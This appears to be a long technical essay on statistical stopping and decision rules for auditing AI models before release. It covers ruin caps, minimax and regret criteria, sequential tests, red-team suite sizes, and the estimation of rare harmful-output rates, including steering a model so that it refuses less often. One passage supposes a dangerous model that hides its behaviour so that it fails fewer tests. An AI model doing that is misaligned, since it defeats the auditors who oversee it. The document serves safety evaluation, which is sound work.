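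**Exponential utility** weights each loss Z by e^(aZ), so large losses count far more than small ones. When aZ is small, minimizing the expected value of e^(aZ) is close to minimizing the average loss plus a/2 times its variance. Because e^(a(past + future)) equals e^(a × past) times e^(a × future), past costs don't affect the best decision, which makes the calculation easy. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2017) shows that the evaluator needs only the latest observation and the current probabilities of the hidden states. With most other utility functions, the evaluator also needs to know the total cost so far.

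It is difficult to choose a value for *a*. In the running example, a value of one ten-millionth gives a break-even probability of about 1 in 17,000, while a value ten times larger gives about 1 in 22 million. Few evaluators could justify preferring one value to the other, so exponential utility seems a poor choice for audits despite its convenient mathematics.

### Ruin by accumulated losses

In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) adds a budget B, and the game ends when losses use it up. Its main example is a medical trial that has to stop if patients do too badly.

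Riou and colleagues prove that for any strategy, there are payoffs for which a different one would do better by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the game. In ordinary bandit problems, by contrast, a single strategy can come close to the best possible result whatever the payoffs. They also derive a lower bound on the chance of ruin and find strategies that attain it, and they construct a strategy whose total reward no other strategy can improve on in one situation without doing worse in another.

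The safest option may not be the most profitable. Suppose option A gains one unit 10% of the time and loses one 1% of the time, while option B gains one unit 60% of the time and loses one 30% of the time. B earns more than three times as much on average. But a player who starts with five units and always chooses B has a 3.1% chance of eventually going bankrupt, compared with 0.001% for A. It makes sense to build up a reserve with A before switching to B.

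Veroutis and Godin tested their penalty in 1,000 simulated games of 500 rounds, with eight options. Without any penalty, their agent survived 35% of the games. A penalty of 10 raised this to 70% and a penalty of 100 to 74%. The average final budget rose too, from 1.49 to 1.84, because a ruined agent can't earn anything more. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lifted survival by only one percentage point and reduced the average budget. About a quarter of the games still ended in ruin, so no penalty they tried would have met a 10% cap on the chance of ruin.

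If only false acceptances are ruinous, an evaluator can satisfy any cap on the chance of ruin by discarding every candidate, whereas the simulated agent had to choose one of its options in every round. But the agent could see ruin approaching as its budget shrank. An evaluator may get no such warning, because the irreversible release of a dangerous model can cause ruin in one step.

### Asking for help

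An evaluator who is unsure can also consult someone more reliable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that meets a situation in each round and either acts by itself or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before, the agent tries to maximize

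μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T,

its chance of surviving all T rounds. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. In standard learning theory the payoffs are added instead, and an agent can make any number of costly mistakes as long as its average loss per round shrinks to zero. Here the total chance of catastrophe has to shrink to zero, or at least to the mentor's level.

In general this is impossible without constant supervision. If the agent asks the mentor in a smaller and smaller share of rounds, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, so catastrophe is almost certain even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking in one. There are many more sections than questions, so the agent usually has to guess. There are also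 far fewer sections than rounds, so each section is wide enough for a wrong guess to be dangerous.

The argument would fail if there were as many sections as rounds, because a wrong guess would then carry a risk of at most L/(2T), where L limits how quickly danger can change between similar situations. Even an agent that guessed wrong in every round would survive with a probability of at least about e^(−L/2). A risk per round proportional to 1/T adds up to a fixed total, which is also why dividing a lifetime limit equally among the rounds works.

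Plaut and colleagues then show that both the regret and the rate of asking can fall to zero under two conditions:

- An action that the mentor would take in one situation must be almost as safe in similar ones. They call this local generalization.
- The mentor's behaviour must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Technically, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with inputs that don't concentrate too heavily on a few points. Both dimensions measure how varied the behaviour in the class can be.

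Their algorithm mostly follows what it has learned, but asks the mentor when a situation is too different from those it has asked about before.

For an evaluator, the mentor could be a slow and expensive investigation by experts, and local generalization would mean that the experts' verdict on one model holds for similar models. GPT-6.2 Astra behaved very differently from its predecessors, so relying on this is risky. The guarantee also takes effect very slowly. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 1)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about two million times as many rounds. Asking for help can therefore work in principle, but the result can't certify an evaluator who will judge a few dozen models.

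### Does caution mean longer testing?

The theory of risk-averse stopping does not simply confirm the intuition that a more risk-averse evaluator will test for longer. Bäuerle and Rieder, and Bäuerle and Popp (2016) in *Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, both prove that a more risk-averse decision-maker will not stop later. Their introductions, which are apparently mistaken, give the opposite direction. Bäuerle and Rieder's says that such a person stops later, and Bäuerle and Popp's says that they "will not stop earlier".

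Both theorems apply to someone selling a house. Accepting an offer gives the seller a known amount, while waiting brings uncertain offers and further costs, so a more risk-averse seller has more reason to sell now. Bäuerle and Popp find that a seller with exponential utility who is risk-averse enough should take the current offer, however good later ones might be.

The opposite result holds in a different kind of problem. In *Investment, Hedging, and Consumption Smoothing*, Miao and Wang (2004) consider an entrepreneur deciding when to start a project with uncertain cash flows. Risk aversion delays the investment because it lowers the value of the project by more than it lowers the value of waiting. A later version of their work, *Investment, consumption and hedging under incomplete markets*, finds that risk aversion speeds up the investment if the payoff is a lump sum. The effect depends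 on whether the decision ends the uncertainty or leaves the decision-maker exposed to it.

Accepting a model is like starting the project, because the model may still turn out to be dangerous after testing stops. Discarding a model is more like selling the house, because it ends the risk of disaster and, in the running example, loses at most 1,000 units. An evaluator who becomes more averse to ruin should therefore be slower to accept a model and, if anything, quicker to discard one.

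Doubt about the prior can shorten testing as well. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) analyses a sequential test by someone who considers several priors plausible and wants a decision robust to all of them. When the two errors are equally bad, this person may stop even though anyone who held just one of those priors would continue.

*A Note on Optimal Experimentation under Risk Aversion* (Novák and Willems, 2018) shows that a more risk-averse person may be more willing to try an uncertain option, because trying it reduces later uncertainty. This happens when a good option would pay small amounts often, so that its quality soon becomes clear. The result does not support the argument that a cautious developer should release an AI model early to learn how it behaves in real use, if the release could be ruinous. In the paper, a bad option merely pays nothing, and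 the person can go back to the safe one.

### Choosing the limit

None of these formulas determines the cap. Riou and colleagues suggest that an ethics committee could set the ruin threshold before a trial begins. Setting it early makes it harder to relax for a promising candidate, but the committee still has to choose a number, and it may base that choice on what others do. *Evolutionarily optimal risk aversion* (Chmura, Nguyen and Biermann, 2026) models how people in an experiment adjusted their risk aversion after learning about the risky choices of others. If AI developers behave similarly, one company's lax cap could lead others to loosen theirs.

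An auditor can check a cap by calculating the false-acceptance loss it implies. In the running example, a cap of 1 in 10 million leads to roughly the same decisions as the expected-value rule with a loss of 150 million units. Someone who proposes that cap but finds the implied loss absurd should reconsider either the cap or their view of the loss.

The cap also treats candidates with nearly the same risk very differently. Suppose the cap is 1 in 10,000. A candidate with 82 clean tests has a probability of danger of about 1 in 9,900, which is too high. One more clean test lowers it to about 1 in 10,900, and the candidate passes. If testing has to end after 82 tests, the evaluator must discard the model even if it would save thousands of lives, yet could accept a trivial chatbot that had passed 83. This is hard to defend when the estimated probabilities are so rough.

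A cap can also cause too little testing if the evaluator ignores any risk below it. Such an evaluator will stop after the 83rd clean test, even though another test would add only 1 unit of loss and avert an expected loss of about 80. The expected-value rule continues to 127 clean tests, by which time the probability of danger is 66 times lower. A loose cap can therefore make an evaluator less safe than having no cap. It is better to require each candidate to satisfy both the cap and the expected-value rule.

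Caps on single releases are also easy to evade. A developer could split one risky release into ten smaller ones, each just under the cap. A lifetime limit prevents this if the developer has to count all ten.

### When both errors are ruinous

A cap works best when one choice is safe, but the power-grid operator has no safe choice if a bad repair model could itself bring down the grid. With a cap of c on each error, the evaluator may accept only when p is at most c and discard only when p is at least 1 − c. Given enough time, the SPRT can keep both error rates within such limits.

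A deadline can make it impossible to meet both caps. Suppose the operator caps the chance of ruin at 0.1% and has time for only 50 tests, with the prior and flag rates of the running example. If all 50 tests are clean, the probability that the model is dangerous is still 0.21%, so accepting it would exceed the cap on ruin. Discarding it would exceed the other cap, because there is a 99.8% chance that the model is safe. Neither choice is allowed, even though the operator should clearly accept the model.

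The rule therefore needs a fallback for when no choice satisfies the caps. The natural fallback is to choose the smaller chance of ruin, which means accepting whenever p is below one half. One half is also the break-even probability when the two losses are equal. If one catastrophe would be much worse than the other, the evaluator has to compare their sizes, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

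Sometimes there is no evidence to favour either choice, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem that Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without further information, no strategy can guarantee a good result. Under conditions like those of the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with access to a mentor can earn an average reward that approaches the mentor's while asking for help less and less often, even though some errors are irreversible.

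A grid operator with no such adviser has to arrange a safeguard before the audit starts, either a second sound candidate in reserve or a way to disconnect a faulty model before it does serious damage. Either one would make one of the two errors recoverable and give the operator a safe choice again.

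## Stopping by the worst case

Both rules so far depend on a prior probability of danger, and evaluators may have no good grounds for choosing one for a new kind of AI model. Wald's alternative was the minimax rule, under which the evaluator picks the procedure with the smallest worst-case loss. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes Wald's 1950 explanation that a minimax solution seems reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". The evaluator still has to judge which states of the world are possible, because the worst case is the largest loss in any of those states, however unlikely, and the evaluator leaves all other states out.

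### The least favourable prior

A small audit shows how to find a minimax rule. Suppose the evaluator can run one test without adding to the loss, and the test flags a dangerous candidate 80% of the time and a sound one 20% of the time. The loss is 300 units for a false acceptance and 100 for a false rejection. The obvious policy is to accept the candidate after a clean test and reject it after a flag. Its expected loss is 60 units if the candidate is dangerous and 20 if it is sound, so its worst case is 60.

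The evaluator can do better by discarding some candidates at random even after a clean test. If *a* is the probability of accepting after a clean test, the expected loss is 60*a* for a dangerous candidate and 100 − 80*a* for a sound one. Both losses are about 43 units when *a* is 5/7. Raising *a* would increase the first loss, and lowering it would increase the second.

A Bayesian calculation leads to the same rule if it starts from a particular prior. Suppose that 4/7 of candidates, or 57%, are dangerous. A clean test then brings the odds of danger to 1 to 3, the break-even point, where accepting and discarding are equally good. An evaluator who knows this prior can reduce the expected loss to 43 units at best. Any other prior would allow a lower loss, so 57% is the least favourable prior. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) describes the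 problem as a game in which an imaginary opponent chooses the prior and the evaluator chooses the rule. The minimax rule is a best reply to the opponent's best choice.

The two losses come out equal for a geometric reason. On a graph against the prior p, the lowest achievable expected loss is a concave curve. The expected loss of any single rule is a straight line,

p × (loss if dangerous) + (1 − p) × (loss if sound).

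The line that touches the curve at its top is flat, which means the two losses are equal. Here the curve has a corner at the top, so the evaluator has to mix two rules to get a flat line, and therefore discards some candidates with clean tests at random. If the top is at p = 0 or p = 1, the losses may differ.

The method also works for longer audits, where the evaluator uses the Bayesian thresholds for the least favourable prior. Blackwell and colleagues covered both minimax and Bayesian solutions in their 1949 paper.

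This protection increases the average loss when dangerous candidates are uncommon. If 20% of candidates are dangerous, the obvious policy loses 28 units on average, while the minimax rule still loses 43. If 90% are dangerous, the obvious policy loses 56. An evaluator who can defend a range of priors can compromise by minimizing the worst expected loss within that range. For priors between 10% and 40%, the worst case is 40%, and the obvious policy is best, with an expected loss of 36 units.

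### Loss, regret and "never approve"

Researchers use "worst case" to mean at least three criteria. In the table, R(d, s) is the expected loss of rule d in state s, θ is the candidate's true flag rate, and N is the number of tests.

| Criterion | What the evaluator minimizes |
|---|---|
| Minimax loss | The maximum over s of R(d, s) |
| Minimax regret | The maximum over s of R(d, s) − (lowest possible loss in s) |
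| Kiefer-Weiss | The maximum over θ of E_θ[N], with limits on both error rates |

Leonard Savage proposed the second criterion in 1951. Regret is how much more a decision maker loses than someone who knows the true state and acts at once. The first two criteria agree whenever the best possible outcome is equally good in every state. This was true of the small audit, because a correct decision had a loss of zero whether the candidate was sound or dangerous.

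They differ if the evaluator counts actual gains and losses. Suppose that accepting a sound model gains 100 units, accepting a dangerous one loses 300, and discarding either has no effect. Discarding every candidate then has a maximum loss of zero. Any rule that might accept a dangerous candidate has a positive expected loss when the candidate is dangerous, so the minimax-loss rule is never to accept anything. Certainty of danger is now a least favourable prior, which no test result can change.

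Epanomeritakis and Viviano point out the same problem in public policy decisions, where never approving a policy minimizes the worst-case loss. Savage had already called this criterion "ultrapessimistic" because it can make someone ignore any amount of relevant evidence.

Minimax regret avoids this by counting missed benefits as losses. In the same example, discarding a sound model has a regret of 100 units, so the evaluator returns to the small audit and accepts five in seven of the candidates with clean tests.

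An auditor can also use regret to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Epanomeritakis and Viviano consider someone with an estimate of a policy's effect who can adopt the policy, reject it or pay for one more study. The best rule is to adopt it if the estimate is more than τ standard errors above zero, reject it if the estimate is more than τ standard errors below zero, and pay for the study otherwise. The threshold τ falls as the study becomes more expensive. The conventional threshold of 1.96 makes sense only if an equally precise second study costs about 0.15% of a standard error, with the cost measured in the same units as the policy's effect.

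They also calculate the A-value, the cost above which another study is no longer worthwhile. For 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout, the median A-value was about $3,500. If a follow-up study cost $500,000, only three programmes would justify one. Adusumilli's *How to sample and when to stop sampling* derives minimax-regret rules for experiments that can stop at any time and in which each observation has a cost.

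### Why regret needs bounds

Epanomeritakis and Viviano's threshold doesn't depend on how large the policy's effect could be. Adopting a very harmful policy would be a worse mistake, but the harm would also be easier to detect, so the worst case is a policy with a moderate effect.

This doesn't always happen. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, study an experiment on m members of a population of N. Half of the m people get each treatment, and everyone else then gets whichever did better. If the treatments differ by τ (here the size of the effect) and the experiment picks the worse one with probability e, the regret is

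m × |τ| / 2 + (N − m) × |τ| × e.

The first term is the harm to participants who got the worse treatment. If τ has no upper limit, neither does this term, so every sample size has infinite worst-case regret. Limiting τ alone isn't enough to choose a sample size, because if outcomes can be arbitrarily noisy, the experiment may be no better than a coin toss, and every sample size has the same worst-case regret of N/2 times the largest possible effect.

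With known noise and a limit on τ, the criterion does select a sample size, but it varies a great deal with the limit. Kawato and Sakaguchi give these results for standard deviations of 2 and 4 in the two groups:

| Population (N) | Sample size if effects are at most 1 | At most 3 | At most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 30 | 12 |
| 500 | 100 | 56 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 86 | 36 |
| 5,000 | 534 | 244 | 106 |

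Raising the limit on effect size shrinks the experiment, because large effects are easy to detect and do more harm to participants. Someone who raised the limit to be cautious would therefore test fewer people.

Kawato and Sakaguchi prefer to rule out a sample size only if some other size does better no matter what the truth is. Under their approximations, an experiment on a third of the population always has less regret than a larger one, but they cannot rule out any sample size below a third without more information. If the effect is known to be between 0.05 and 0.20 times their measure of the noise, the remaining sample sizes for a population of 20,000 are those between 402 and 2,622.

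An audit of an AI model needs similar bounds. In Epanomeritakis and Viviano's model, a more harmful policy produces a clearer signal, but a more harmful AI model does not necessarily fail more tests, and one that hides its behaviour may fail fewer. If the loss from a false acceptance is unlimited, the evaluator must discard every model, as under the expected-value rule, which is the outcome that using regret was supposed to avoid.

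The evaluator also has to assume some minimum difference between the flag rates of dangerous and sound candidates. If the rates could be equal, the worst-case regret in the small audit would be 75 units however many tests the evaluator ran, and the best rule would be to run no paid tests and accept one candidate in four at random. That rule would be hard to defend publicly, and it shows how much a worst-case analysis depends on the states it includes.

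### The case for regret

Manski's main argument for regret is that it takes account of how much an error matters. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, criticizes the convention in medical trials of allowing a 5% chance of one error and a 10–20% chance of the other. The theory of hypothesis testing gives no reason for these figures, and they stay the same whether a mistake would be trivial or fatal. When there are two options, regret is simply

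(probability of the error) × (size of the loss).

In the running example, a 5% chance of discarding a sound candidate has a regret of 50 units, the same as a 1 in 200,000 chance of a false acceptance. Anyone who limits both error rates to 5% treats the two losses as equal.

Manski also objects to placing the whole burden of proof on the new option. In an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19, 19 of the 99 patients given the drugs died, compared with 25 of the 100 given only standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the investigators concluded that the drugs had no observed benefit. Manski argues that deferring to standard care made little sense when no treatment for the new disease had a good record. The same argument applies to an AI audit if discarding the candidate would leave people exposed to a serious danger.

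Regret can also justify smaller trials. A melanoma trial enrolled 1,939 patients to compare surgery with observation. Its designers considered a five-percentage-point difference in survival important and accepted a 17% chance of missing it, which implies a tolerable regret of 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.0085. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret within that limit, after allowing for a side effect of the surgery. The smaller sample is enough only because a moderate chance of a moderate loss is tolerable, so an evaluator should not expect a similar saving when a false acceptance would be ruinous.

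### Objections to regret

Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an option nobody would choose can change the decision between the others. Suppose a developer can release a model with restrictions or shelve it, and might also be able to issue a public warning about it. The warning would help other developers if the model is dangerous but would do needless damage if it is sound.

| Option | Gain if sound | Gain if dangerous | Largest regret without the warning option | Largest regret with it |
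|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | 60 | −50 | 50 | 70 |
| Shelving | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Public warning | −100 | 20 | n/a | 160 |

If a warning is impossible, restricted release has a smaller maximum regret than shelving. If a warning is possible, the best outcome for a dangerous model rises from 0 to 20 units. This adds 20 units to the regret of releasing such a model, so shelving becomes the better choice, even though the warning is the worst of the three options.

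Manski replies that this dependence isn't harmful in itself. If only one choice minimizes the maximum regret, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. This is less reassuring in an audit where the developer writes the list of options and could add one to get a preferred result. The evaluator should therefore finalize the list before testing begins.

Worst-case reasoning can also be unstable over time. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies someone who holds several priors, updates each separately and always acts on the worst. Compared with a Bayesian, this person tests too much when uncertainty is modest. To counteract that tendency, they may stop too early when uncertainty is high. An evaluator can avoid the problem by committing to a minimax rule at the start. Epanomeritakis and Viviano show that their rule remains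 the best choice after every result for someone who updates the least favourable prior.

*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* shows that a decision-maker who has several priors and is consistent over time can do best by learning nothing, so consistency does not guarantee that they will test at all.

### The longest average audit

The third criterion concerns the length of the audit. The SPRT is the fastest test when the candidate's flag rate matches one of the two hypotheses, but it can be very slow when the rate falls between them. Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss therefore looked for the test that keeps both error rates within their limits and has the smallest average length at whichever flag rate makes that average largest.

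Novikov and Farkhshatov (2022), in *Design and performance evaluation in Kiefer-Weiss problems when sampling from discrete exponential families*, find such tests by computer. They choose an intermediate flag rate and use backward induction to minimize the average test length at that rate plus a penalty for each kind of error. They then adjust the rate until the test designed for it also has its greatest average length there. No other test with the same error rates has a shorter worst-case average length.

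One of their examples distinguishes a 5% rate from an 8% rate, with a 0.1% chance of each type of error. Results arrive in groups of three, and the table gives the average number of groups.

| True rate | SPRT | Kiefer-Weiss test | Fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 329 | 383 | 847 |
| 6.3% | 1,053 | 655 | 847 |
| 8% | 285 | 335 | 847 |

The Kiefer-Weiss test is about 17% longer than the SPRT when one of the hypotheses is true, but 38% shorter at the intermediate rate. It never needs more than 1,355 groups, while 1% of SPRTs at that rate run to about 4,100 or more. This seems a good tradeoff for an outside tester with a deadline.

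*The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (Fauss, Poor and Zoubir, 2026) goes further and limits the test's average length for every possible sequence of results, including sequences from a candidate that changes during the audit. The test has a budget of remaining observations. When so few remain that they are unlikely to change the decision, a weighted random draw determines whether the test stops or continues with a larger budget.

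In an example with rates of one third and two thirds and an average of 20 observations, this reduces the sum of the two error rates from about 13% for a fixed-size test to 11%. However, the longest of 100,000 simulated runs took 2,150 observations, so limiting the average does not guarantee that an audit will meet its deadline. The error rates also apply only if one of the two original hypotheses is true. A candidate that behaves in some other way can't prolong the average audit, but it might still be wrongly accepted.

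### Flag rates known only within bounds

Robust tests protect against both errors and delay when the flag rates are uncertain. Peter Huber pioneered them for fixed sample sizes. The idea is to design the test for the sound and dangerous candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

An evaluator may know only that sound candidates produce flags at most 2% of the time and dangerous ones at least 5% of the time. The hardest pair of rates to distinguish is then 2% and 5%. An SPRT designed for this pair also keeps error rates within their limits for every other pair, because a higher flag rate only makes acceptance less likely. With a false-acceptance limit of 1 in 1,000, a candidate that produces no flags is accepted after 223 tests, compared with 73 when the rates are known to be 1% and 10%.

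Unreliable grading can have a similar effect. If the true rates are 1% and 10% but up to 5% of results could be arbitrarily corrupted, a sound candidate's flag rate could be as high as 5.95% and a dangerous one's as low as 9.5%. The required clean run rises to 180 tests. If more than about 8.3% of results could be corrupted, the two ranges overlap and no amount of testing can reliably separate the candidates. Improving the grading would then be more useful than collecting more results.

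Fauß, Poor and Zoubir (2018), in *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes*, extend Huber's approach to sequential tests. They insist on controlling the length of the test as well as its error rates, since a test could avoid mistakes by postponing its decision indefinitely. This makes the worst case harder to find, because the least favourable flag rate can depend on the results so far. An opponent trying to prolong the audit would try to keep the evidence away from both limits.

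### When no choice is safe

Minimax loss looks cautious in most audits because discarding the candidate has a small loss in every state. A power-grid operator may have no such option. Suppose discarding the last available repair model leaves the grid down for ten days. Accepting a sound model prevents the outage, but accepting a dangerous one makes it last eleven days. Minimax loss compares only the worst cases, so under this rule the operator should discard the model even after a thousand clean tests. If the estimated outage from a dangerous model were nine days instead of eleven, the operator should accept the model without any tests.

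Minimizing the maximum regret gives a more sensible answer. Accepting a dangerous model adds one day to an outage that would have happened anyway, while discarding a sound one causes ten avoidable days of outage. Without any tests, the operator minimizes the maximum regret by accepting the model with probability 10/11.

The choice is harder when the two errors are equally ruinous and either correct decision prevents the disaster. This could happen if the operator has other candidates but only one is sound. Accepting and discarding then have the same worst case and the same maximum regret. Without tests, the minimax rule is to toss a coin, which leaves a 50% chance of ruin in either state. One test with the small audit's 20% error rate in both states would reduce that chance to 20%. Since neither choice is safe, the operator can lower it further only with more or better tests.

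## How much testing can rule out a rare failure

The running example assumes that a dangerous candidate fails one test in ten. A real model might fail only once in a thousand or a million requests and still do great harm, because users send language models billions of requests a day. The evaluator then needs much longer runs of tests without a failure, and for the rarest failures no practical run is long enough.

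### The length of a clean run

Let p be the chance that a model fails any one test, and assume for now that the tests are independent and that every failure produces a flag. The model gets through n tests without a flag with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep this probability at or below α, the evaluator needs (1 − p)^n ≤ α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

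When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. With α at 5%, ln(α) is almost exactly −3, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, after n clean tests, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 520 clean tests, the limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a model that passed is bad also depends on the prior. If nine candidates in ten had a failure rate of 3/n and the rest never failed, 31% of the models that passed would be bad.

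The table gives the length of the clean run needed for two values of α. The last column gives the chance that a model with that failure rate passes all of 520 tests, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public test suite.

| True failure rate | Clean tests for α = 5% | Clean tests for α = 1% | Chance of passing 520 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 59.4% |
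| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 99.5% |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | almost 100% |

In the running example, if dangerous candidates failed one test in 1,000 and sound ones never failed, the evaluator would need about 7,800 clean tests to bring the probability that a candidate is dangerous from 20% to below the break-even point. At one unit per test, that is far more than the 1,000 units lost by discarding a sound model, so under the expected-value rule the evaluator should discard every candidate untested.

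### What public test suites can certify

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a bad model would pass each of eight public red-team suites by luck. A red-team suite is a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of passing StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and a 59.4% chance of passing AdvBench. It has a 12.2% chance of passing even the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep the chance below 5%.

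These figures depend only on the number of prompts. Of the eight suites, one mostly tests whether a model refuses harmless requests and the largest is a multiple-choice quiz, so neither measures harmful answers in the usual way.

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift an evaluator's beliefs, by comparing a model that fails at a given rate with one that fails half as often. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, passing AdvBench without a flag reduces the odds that the tested model is the worse one by about 93%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it reduces those odds by only 23%.

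A single harmful answer in 520 prompts raises the odds that the model is the worse one by 54% at the lower pair of rates. At the higher pair, it divides those odds by about seven, because a model with a 1% failure rate would usually have failed about five times. Kaur correctly says that a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure at the higher pair, but both results favour the safer model.

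Real suites contain less evidence than their size suggests, since many prompts are variations on one template. If a suite consists of groups of m similar prompts and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the usual correction replaces n with

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If the prompts fall into groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, AdvBench's 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. A model that fails on one in 1,000 prompts would then pass roughly 86% of the time. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes it more likely that a flawed model will pass by chance.

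### One in a billion

The target of one failure in a billion comes from aviation. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), safety-critical functions such as flight control must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour of operation. The main European, American and Chinese AI frameworks set no comparable numerical limit.

For this target, the clean-run formula gives about three billion tests (2,995,732,273), which would take 95 years at one test per second. An evaluator could shorten this by running a thousand copies of the model in parallel, if the tests were still independent and someone could grade three billion answers. If each test had to last an hour, as the aviation target implies, the total would be about 340,000 years of operation. The run must also contain no failures, and a model that exactly met the target would have a 95% chance of failing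 at least once.

Aviation authorities require a traceable development process rather than relying on such runs. Engineers must show that the software does what it should under all foreseeable conditions. For ordinary programs, proof can also replace much of the testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor whose possible fault lies in a branch that only 0.57% of inputs reach. A solver proves that the other 99.43% are safe, and the evaluator samples only within that branch, where each run is 176 times as informative. On programs with rare failures concentrated in a few places, the paper's tool needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

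This approach does not yet work for large language models. Levy and Perl note that exact verification becomes impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons. Evaluators of large language models therefore have to get more information out of each test.

### Sharper tests and extrapolation

One way is to use tests that separate good models from bad ones more sharply. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of experts would get a harmful answer from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of sound ones. If the team fails to get one, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If dangerous models failed once in 1,000 prompts and sound ones half as often, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds that much. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of sound models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third.

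The evaluator therefore needs to know both success rates. They can estimate the first by letting the team attack a model known to be dangerous, although Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports this. The whole campaign counts as one test, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the team chooses each prompt based on earlier answers.

Another way is to measure how close each query came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such measurements to forecast failures among far more queries than the evaluator has tested. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if it produced none in the audit. When a model receives a great many queries, much of the risk comes from the few with the highest probabilities. The forecast has four steps:

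1. Estimate the failure probability q of each query in a test set of a few hundred or a thousand.
2. Select the ten queries with the highest values.
3. Plot −ln(−ln q) for these queries against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln q by the same factor. If the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10^−4, the exponent shrinks by a third. The forecast is then 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

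Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Even 34% is high for an evaluator facing a ruinous false acceptance, who should care most about underestimates.

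The forecast assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten worst test queries show how the extreme cases behave. An attacker who adapts to the model breaks the first assumption. The second is hard to check because the queries that would reveal an error are missing from the test set. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute, rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

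### Making the failure common

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a cheaper way to measure each query's failure probability. The idea is to sample from a different model that fails often and then correct for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create this second model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. If P(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the unsafe version does, the estimate is the average over k answers from the unsafe version of

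h(x) × P(x) / Q(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives one in five. In 500 attempts, the original has a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers, while the unsafe version produces about 100. If each of those 100 answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original, each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, and the estimate of the original's rate is 100 / 2,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

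Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling. They also found that trying each request only once makes a model look safer than it is. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered only 1.6% of the StrongREJECT requests harmfully in one attempt each. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

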